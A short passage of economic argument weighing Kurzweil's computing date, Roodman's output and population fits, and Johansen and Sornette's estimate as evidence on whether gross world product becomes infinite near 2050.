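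Kurzweil's date adds almost no support to the prediction that gross world product (GWP) will become infinite near 2050, because computers can cross his threshold without that happening. It would support the prediction only if cheap computation caused output to accelerate, and Roodman's data contain no information about that.

Roodman's fit to population is stronger evidence for the opposite conclusion. If population and output became infinite together, his two median dates should be similar, but they are 2047 for output and 2175 for population. The standard error for population is 48 years, so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors. If the two fits were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Johansen and Sornette could answer that population has already begun to round off, but that rounding would also have distorted their own date of 2056.
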